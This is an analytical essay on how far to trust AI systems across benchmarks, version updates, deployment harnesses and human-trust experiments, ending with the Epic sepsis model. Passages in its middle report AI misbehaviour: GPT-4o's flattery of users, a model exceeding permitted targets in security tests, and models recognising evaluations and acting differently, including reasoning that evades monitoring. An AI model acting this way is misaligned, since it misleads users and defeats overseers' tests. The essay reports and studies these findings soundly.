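Astra's performance also varied greatly between kinds of work. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers routine workflows in business software. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because testers can make any test harder. The ranking of models is more informative, and it also changes from test to test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 trailed Astra by about ten points on both tests but beat it by about eight on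 Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) describes a Google model that led the overall index in October but came first on only four of the index's nine tests.

Scores on puzzles seem to be a particularly weak guide to everyday usefulness. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on the ARC puzzles with their ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that did better on the puzzles often wasn't the one that people preferred. (Popularity isn't accuracy either, so this doesn't settle which models judge better.)

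Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average score can hide where a model fails. Two models may have the same average although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. People usually expect a source that can do hard things to manage easy ones. This mostly holds for human experts but seems to hold less well for some AI systems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's assessment, backed by mostly negative reactions from other users. If it is right, success on hard problems is poor evidence that the model will understand an ordinary request.

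### New versions under old names

A track record belongs to a particular version of a system, but the system's name often stays the same when the version changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what tossing a coin would achieve. GPT-3.5, the older model, got much better at the same task.

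Part of the reason was that GPT-4 had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. So the update may not have destroyed the ability, but a user who kept typing the same question got much worse answers. Both models are now obsolete and the exact figures no longer matter, but the study still shows that an unannounced update can reverse which of two systems does better on a task.

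In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o passed its tests, but the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

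Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the good results and released the update. Three days after completing the release, it began to restore the previous version.

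Here the company's experts noticed something that its measurements had missed. This is a problem for Grundmann's view that a person's own sense that an answer looks wrong shouldn't count against an authority. The testers were experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model, though, so their example doesn't show that an ordinary user's reaction deserves the same weight. The users in the trial liked the faulty version. (Experiments have studied more closely how people's trust responds to errors and changes.)

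An updated model can be worse than the old version at some tasks. Customers may reasonably expect it to be at least as good at everything, even when the vendor gives it a new number. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but no higher on coding. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points overall but lost 14 on one of the coding tests, mainly because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor.

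Copies of the same model can also perform differently on the same day. Many companies host copies of models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 such copies of six models with reference copies that the testers ran themselves. Twenty-four scored lower than the reference by more than the margin of error. If all the copies had been equally good, only two or three would have done so by chance.

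The worst results came from settings that customers are unlikely to ask about. One host cut off the output of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 after about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), often before it had finished reasoning. That copy scored 7.6% on a set of scientific questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference copy. Two hosts of another model, Muse Spark Open, turned text such as booking numbers into ordinary numbers, which made many of the model's calls to other software fail. Those two copies did nearly as well as the reference copy on the remaining tests.

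Some changes that sound riskier did no measurable harm. Three hosts ran GLM-5.3 Flash with much less precise weights to save money, and all three matched the reference within the margin of error. All 22 copies of one DeepSeek model matched too. A customer could easily have misjudged which of these changes called for a new test.

### From the test to actual use

Deployment is a change of conditions, because customers seldom use a model the way its testers did. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, places a model in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

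The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, as the programmer Willison describes it, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found earlier that two settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

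Neither score is the model's true accuracy. A company that builds a product with the simpler harness should expect something nearer the lower figure, even if the announcement gives the higher one. A failure can also make a model seem less capable than it is, since the model that could not pass the second level needed only a better memory of what it had already tried.

#### Models that recognise tests

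Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked them which were which. When one test and one real session were compared at random, the models rated the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

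The study's real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The models also rated sessions written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, so part of what they detected was writing style. Finally, the researchers asked a direct question, and a model that can answer it doesn't necessarily think about being tested when nobody asks.

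A model's unprompted remarks are a poor measure of what it can recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so counting only the remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests. Where a developer allows it, researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier reading this activity could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well.

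A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and some experiments suggest that it can. When researchers artificially strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in the simulation is real.

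If a model behaves differently in tests and in real use, reweighting an old test to match a new mix of cases can't help, because the test contains no cases that the model treated as real. OpenAI found that on difficult or impossible security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way in real use. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, which could make it harder to find out whether the model had recognised a test.

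Most of this research is about safety, and there is much less evidence that models judge ordinary questions differently when they detect signs of a test. Radiology software that reads only images has no obvious way of determining who will see the result. The worry is greater for agents, which act over many steps and receive much more information about their surroundings. Li and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which models recognised tests best when acting as agents.

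### Whether a system signals its own limits

On factual questions, Lange's worry that AI systems seldom signal their own limits now applies to some systems much more than to others. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, rather than declining or answering in part. In October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

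The calculation leaves out the questions the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. For three of the models, the published scores are enough to estimate the outcomes of every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of its full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
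| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Opus answers the most questions correctly of the three, but a user has much better reason to believe an answer from Argon than one from Opus. Which model helps her more depends on how well she can handle the questions it does not fully answer. Suppose she accepts every full answer and can find the right answer herself for 60% of the rest. She will have about 76 right answers using Opus, 78 using Argon and 80 using Carbon. If she could find only 40% of the rest, she would get about four more right answers with Opus than with Argon. A model that declines some questions does part of the sorting that the doctor in the earlier example had to do between routine and unusual cases.

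A low rate alone isn't a reason to defer to a model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The most knowledgeable models also don't necessarily decline more often when they should. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, with right answers to 79% of the questions, but judging by its overall score, it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest.

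Buyers should also check what a company means by hallucination. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis reports 50%. OpenAI's test measures false claims the model makes about its own abilities, such as saying it can use a tool it doesn't have. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed this figure to 2% around the time of the launch.

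These rates all concern facts that a model never learned or can't recall. They don't show whether it will express uncertainty about a fact that has changed since its training. It may answer as confidently as before, like the software that ignored healed fractures. Tasks that require judgement and have no agreed right answer are even harder to test this way.

A model's tendency to decline questions can change as quickly as its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier set of questions. Two months later it had risen again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at medium. A user who has learned that a model declines when it can't answer would need to check that again after an update or a change to the reasoning setting.

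## Experiments on how people extend and withdraw trust

Most users probably never run such checks. They judge a system by what they have already seen it do, and apply that judgement to new questions, new versions and sometimes other systems. Experimenters have measured how far people extend this trust and how quickly they withdraw it when a system gets worse.

### Guessing what else a system can do

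In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The survey produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

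Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a sitcom correctly doesn't conclude that it can do arithmetic. People revised more readily after wrong answers than after right ones. A statistical model that the researchers trained on the survey estimated the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The researchers then used this statistical model to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. GPT-4 fitted best for users who accept an answer whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, which makes sense if mistakes do little harm. It fitted worst for users who insist on 99% confidence because mistakes would harm them seriously.

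An example adapted from the paper shows how a more capable model can serve people worse. One model can do arithmetic and no other mathematics. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Impressed by the second model, she asks it 100 questions of each of the three types and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She was better off with the weaker model if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

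The survey is weak evidence that this happened with GPT-4. GPT-4 still fitted best at a threshold of 90%, and at 99% the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores also depend on estimated beliefs, since the survey did not identify the model participants were judging.

People also seem to assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but the model was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Yet for every ten-percentage-point rise in a problem's human failure rate, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and 3.2 points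 for ChatGPT. They did distinguish between the AI and a human, but only about half as much as the results warranted.

#### What the assumption costs

Dreyfuss and Raux then let people learn from experience. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to hand a problem to a human or to the AI, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

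At the end, each participant chose a human or the AI for ten more problems of each type. When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and came with a humanlike description, 34% of participants chose it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Someone who over-adopted in this way could expect about 13.2 right answers out of 20 instead of 14.4, a fairly small loss. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the researchers had picked the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so 34% isn't an estimate of how common over-adoption is elsewhere.

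In a field trial, people made the opposite mistake and rejected a good system because its errors looked strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot. All of these answers were useless, but some were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a human might have misheard the question that way. Advice on brands of baby food is much odder.

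Of the parents who saw the odder failures, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only about six people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) went on to use it. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and most of its answers were very useful. This somewhat supports Grundmann's warning that a layperson's sense of absurdity is a poor reason to reject an authority.

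Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same dislike of easy mistakes but mostly did not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

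The two studies may be compatible. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to guess from any one failure. The errors also followed an obvious pattern, and people may not mind a strange tool if they can tell where it will fail. In a questionnaire, errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more. They may have disliked those errors without changing what they would pay.

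The bids also fell by only six cents between one error and five, which is less than one might expect. If the tool kept failing at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five, a fall of 20 cents. Participants bid only 27 cents after one error, and they may have doubted their own part in the work, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But even if we scale the values down in proportion to that bid, the fall should have been about 12 cents.

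#### Which results will last

GPT-4's place among the eight models and ChatGPT 3.5's even performance on easy and hard problems describe two obsolete systems, and a newer model could fit people's expectations better or worse. The tendency to judge AI by human standards should change more slowly because it comes from people rather than from the models, but researchers have to test each new model to learn whether this tendency misleads people.

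He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) make a similar distinction in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They asked people to make choices, such as between safer and riskier payments, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That error would shrink if a later model chose more as people do. But participants also predicted that the AI would share their own tastes, so a cautious person expected more caution than a bold one did. When two people predict different choices by the same model, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the model is. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

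### Carrying a belief into the next task

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's experience with an AI on one task affects what they expect of it on the next. They gave 240 people ten questions in each of three tasks, in random order, with help from a simulated AI. They scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Before each question, participants decided whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

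Participants carried over some of their belief about the AI's accuracy between tasks. If one participant's estimate was ten points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next. Participants delegated more to the AI when they thought it was accurate and less when they felt confident in their own answers.

Some of this link may reflect temperament. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task with a belief roughly eight points higher, so trusting people would give high estimates before and after any task. But when the researchers left the previous belief out of the calculation, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Temperament can't explain that, because the order of tasks was random.

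#### Is it irrational to carry a belief over?

Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset as the rational benchmark and any carry-over as a departure from it. That would be right if an AI system's accuracy on one task didn't help predict its accuracy on another. But models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, so someone who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar has learned a little about how good it is in general.

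The reasonable amount of carry-over depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Suppose systems vary equally in their accuracy on two tasks, and the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.35. Under a simple statistical model, someone who raises their estimate for the first task by ten points should raise their estimate for the second by 3.5. Participants did almost exactly that. They carried over too little if the true correlation is 0.7, and too much if it is 0.1.

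Carrying a belief over from one task to the next misled people in this experiment because each accuracy level occurred only once. After the 90% task, a person would next meet an AI that was right 30% or 60% of the time, and after the 30% task, a better one. Participants presumably didn't know this. They also made some allowance for the task, adjusting their beliefs upwards, compared with grammar, by seven points when they began travel planning and by nine when they began the picture questions. The experiment is good evidence that people carry beliefs over, but it can't show that they should stop doing so.

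A case where people had good reason to separate the tasks and didn't would be stronger evidence of a mistake. The same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, looked for one in *Mind the Gap!* (2025). They asked 32 bilingual writers to each write two charity advertisements, one in English and one in Spanish. The writers could use an assistant based on Llama 3.1, a small model that follows instructions better in English. Half started with the English advertisement and half with the Spanish one.

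The writers who started in English asked the assistant to draft text 28 times for their English advertisement. Those who had already used it in Spanish did so ten times, or 64% less. Poor Spanish drafts may have put them off, but with 16 writers in each group, a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. The writers who started in Spanish also used the drafting tool less in Spanish, so they may have got used to working without it. When 80 people read each group's English advertisements and decided how much to donate, the average donations didn't measurably differ.

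People may carry distrust from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) in which bad predictions by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. After trouble with one vendor's software, a hospital's staff might therefore be reluctant to use a better product from another vendor.

### When a system gets worse

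Trust should also change within a task if the system's accuracy does. The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests how fast people's trust changes. At the start of each task, participants said what they would believe about the AI if its next answer was right and if it was wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how much evidence each starting belief was worth.

Suppose a woman thinks an AI has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. She says that one right answer would raise her estimate to about 64%, and one wrong answer would lower it to about 55%. Someone who had already seen the AI get six out of ten answers right would make the same adjustments. If she now sees it get three out of ten right, the combined record is nine out of 20, so her estimate should fall to 45%. Participants moved about half as far as this calculation requires, which would leave her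 at between 52% and 53%, still thinking the AI more likely to be right than wrong.

The calculation assumes that the AI's accuracy stays constant, as it did within each task. If accuracy might have changed, users should give recent answers more weight than old ones, and a user who is slow compared with the original calculation is even slower compared with one that allows for change.

#### A fall in quality halfway through

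*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. The one closest to a real change of conditions is a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 positions. Players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's suggestions were good 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and 20% of the time after that. The order was reversed for the other group.

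In the ten positions before the AI got worse, 70% of the first group's final moves were good. In the next five positions, only 21% were, and in the last five, 33%. The players' own first choices didn't get worse in the same way, so the AI was the likely cause. Someone who followed every suggestion would have made good moves about 80% of the time before the change and 20% after it, so these players seem to have kept following the AI closely at first. They then began to adapt, but of the 48 players whose recovery Liu could calculate, only four had got back to 90% of their earlier performance by the last five positions.

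Players started withdrawing trust after ten bad positions, but the change was very large. A fall from 80% to 70% would have been much harder to notice.

#### Unfamiliar cases

Often the system hasn't changed but is given cases unlike those it was trained on. According to Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more for unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse.

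*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reported more mixed results. Two of its three tasks were to predict, from different sets of court records, whether a defendant would break the law or the terms of release. The third was to guess someone's profession from a short biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers tested the models on defendants whose ages, or biographies whose lengths, differed from those in the training data. The models' accuracy fell from 68% to 55% and from 66% to 56% in the two court tasks, and from 84% to 77% for professions.

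In both court tasks, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. This fall is not good evidence of a sensible loss of trust, because agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions. Lower accuracy explains part of it. In the first court task, people working alone were right on 61% of familiar cases and 56% of unfamiliar ones. If they and the model had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on 54% of familiar cases and 51% of unfamiliar ones. The rest of the fall may have occurred because people and the model used different cues about younger defendants.

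In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more on the unfamiliar cases, which were shorter biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI because the short texts left them less sure of themselves. This might also help to explain Chiang and Yin's result, because a case that is new to the model may also look difficult to the person. Yet people working alone were right more often on the short biographies (68%) than on the longer ones (64%). If people did rely on the AI because they felt unsure, they misjudged how well they would have done alone.

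#### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

Two of the other studies that Liu reanalysed gave people wrong advice in five cases out of 24. In one, 244 members of the public answered questions about art. The other tested 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
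| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group lost less to bad advice, but it also gained much less from good advice. This may be because they were less willing to change their minds, rather than because of their expertise. The same trade-off appeared among the art participants, where those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A user who trusts a system less after a change is better off only if she becomes more sceptical of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

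### Whether trust comes back

The chess players' performance partly recovered while the AI was still bad, so it doesn't show whether people trust a system again once it has improved. The group whose AI went from bad to good could provide evidence on that, but Liu doesn't report its results separately. Anthis and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues have tracked trust after errors on mathematics and trivia questions, but that research used simple multiple-choice advice.

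Trust may recover slowly. The participants who took in evidence at half the proper rate were slow to raise their trust after successes as well as to lower it after failures. In their writing study, Biswas and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who see an AI system make mistakes at the start often keep using it too little, even after repeated practice with nothing at stake.

Trust can take a long time to recover even when a user keeps a perfect record of a system's accuracy. Suppose a user has seen 100 answers from a system, 90 of them right. After a faulty update, it gets four of the next 20 right, and then the vendor restores its accuracy to 90%. If she counts every answer equally, her estimate at the time of the repair is 78%, and she will need to see about 580 more answers before it reaches 88%. If she sets aside the 20 answers from the faulty version, her estimate returns to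 90% immediately. How quickly her trust recovers therefore depends mostly on whether she knows about the repair and has reason to believe that it worked. Without such a reason, it would be reckless to discard the bad answers.

People who stop using a system also stop collecting evidence about it. In the three-task experiment, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one even when they had answered the question themselves, so sceptics could discover that they had underestimated the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned only how their own choice had done, so anyone who gave up on the AI early would have had no chance to see it succeed. Outside the laboratory, people can drop a system altogether. Lai and colleagues ran a model on a Reddit forum to report abusive comments, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless ones. If the researchers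 had fixed the model the next day, the moderators would have had to agree to another trial to see the improvement.

### What helps people adjust

Explanations did little to help Liu, Lai and Tan's participants. Some participants could change a detail of a case, such as a defendant's age or number of previous arrests, and watch the model's prediction change. In the court tasks, people found the AI more useful with this feature than with ordinary highlighting of important details, but they accepted just as many wrong predictions and their decisions were no better. They were also more likely to name personal characteristics such as age, or race in one of the tasks, as important to their decisions. An explanation that makes a system seem more helpful could do harm after conditions change, when users most need to doubt the system.

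Training had a similar result in a logical reasoning experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, which Liu also reanalysed. A tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but when the AI gave wrong advice, they were right about as often as before. The margin of error is consistent with an improvement of at most about six percentage points.

Simple changes to how and when advice appears look more promising. Dreyfuss and Raux's plain "black box" led more people to the best policy and requires almost nothing to implement. He, Shorrer and Xia report that Noti and Chen's system, which gives advice only when it is likely to help, led to better decisions than one that always gave advice. Liu reports that Nair and colleagues found misleading advice did less damage when people had asked for it than when it appeared unprompted. People who have to ask may already have thought about whether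 they need help.

People can also decide in advance where to trust a system. Lai and colleagues had 240 people write keyword rules for a model that detects abusive comments. The model's decision would count only for comments containing one of the chosen words, and people could test words on a sample of comments to see how the model classified them. The model's flags were correct more often under these rules than when it worked alone. This held both for a model trained on comments from the same community and for one trained on different data.

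For the first model, the combination also did better than simply flagging every comment that contained a listed word. For the model trained on different data, the rules helped with the unfamiliar comments, but flagging by the word list alone would have worked better. In effect, the rules are a small validated domain that users have drawn up for themselves. People would have to write new rules after an update, because the new model might handle badly a word that the old one handled well.

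Biswas and colleagues propose showing users a running score for each task, such as the number of factual answers verified so far. This seems sensible given what they found, but they didn't test it, and someone would have to do the verifying.

### What instant feedback hides

In most of these experiments, people quickly learned the right answer or whether the AI had succeeded. Biswas and colleagues gave this feedback after every question because they needed it to determine how much a belief should change. A programmer also finds out within seconds whether code runs, but a doctor who judges a scan to be clear often gets no such feedback.

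When people don't know the correct answer, they have to judge a system in some other way, perhaps by how fluent it sounds or how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. But the half-speed updating and the chess players' gradual adjustment both come from people who had a steady supply of evidence, so they don't show what people do with almost none.

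Laboratory systems also make far more mistakes than most people would accept from a system they used at work. Experimenters need errors to occur within a few dozen questions, so they use error rates of 10%, 50% or 80%. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, about nine out of ten people who try it on ten cases will see no mistakes, so they can't learn from its failures, however rational they are.

The participants had little to lose, either. Anthis and colleagues' bidders stood to gain 50 cents per diagram, and most of the people who predicted crimes were online workers who would never meet a defendant. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or more anxious to share the responsibility with a machine. A session of 10 or 20 minutes also can't show what happens over years, when users might learn thoroughly how a system behaves, stop paying attention, or lose the skill to judge its answers.

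At work, the amount of evidence can matter more than how well people use it. Suppose a doctor reads 20 scans a day with software that is right 95% of the time, and she eventually learns the truth about two of them. Then a new scanner lowers the software's accuracy to 90%. After 50 working days she has 100 results and can expect ten errors among them instead of five. If nothing had changed, she would see ten or more errors only about 3% of the time, so ten would give her fairly good grounds for suspicion. By then she has used the software on 1,000 scans, and it has got about 50 more wrong than it would have before the change. If each result takes three months to reach her, she will use the software on more than 1,000 further scans before she has the same evidence.

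## Systems in use in hospitals and weather forecasting

Delays like these are normal in hospitals, but in weather forecasting everyone can see within days whether a storm took the predicted path. People in both fields have followed AI systems through changes of conditions and keep records of what happened.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but sepsis is hard to tell apart from other illnesses in its first hours. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict it. The model turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updates the score about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

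Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of those in time, so the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly,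 or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

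#### Predicting sepsis or predicting doctors

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a better explanation of the fall in accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the US health authorities. So at least part of the fall came from testing the model on a different task, and might have appeared even at the hospitals where Epic developed it.

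In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the choice of task matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
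| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than chance before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of this drop is expected because earlier scores are based on fewer test results. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who prescribed antibiotics for a suspected infection could raise the score herself. If she then took the alert as confirmation, she would be counting her own suspicion twice. A model that mostly reflects what doctors have already noticed isn't an epistemic authority for them, even with an AUC of 0.87.

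Other hospitals had similar results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A later meta-analysis of outside tests of Epic's models, summarised in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, put the sepsis model's AUC at 0.65, still below the range Epic had reported.

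#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a different kind of model, which each hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still ran the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. After the new version took over the alerts, the old one kept running in the background so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and on every measure, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, on scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, where the first version had failed.

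| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The figures, including the 0.82, also leave out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable in that hour without one.

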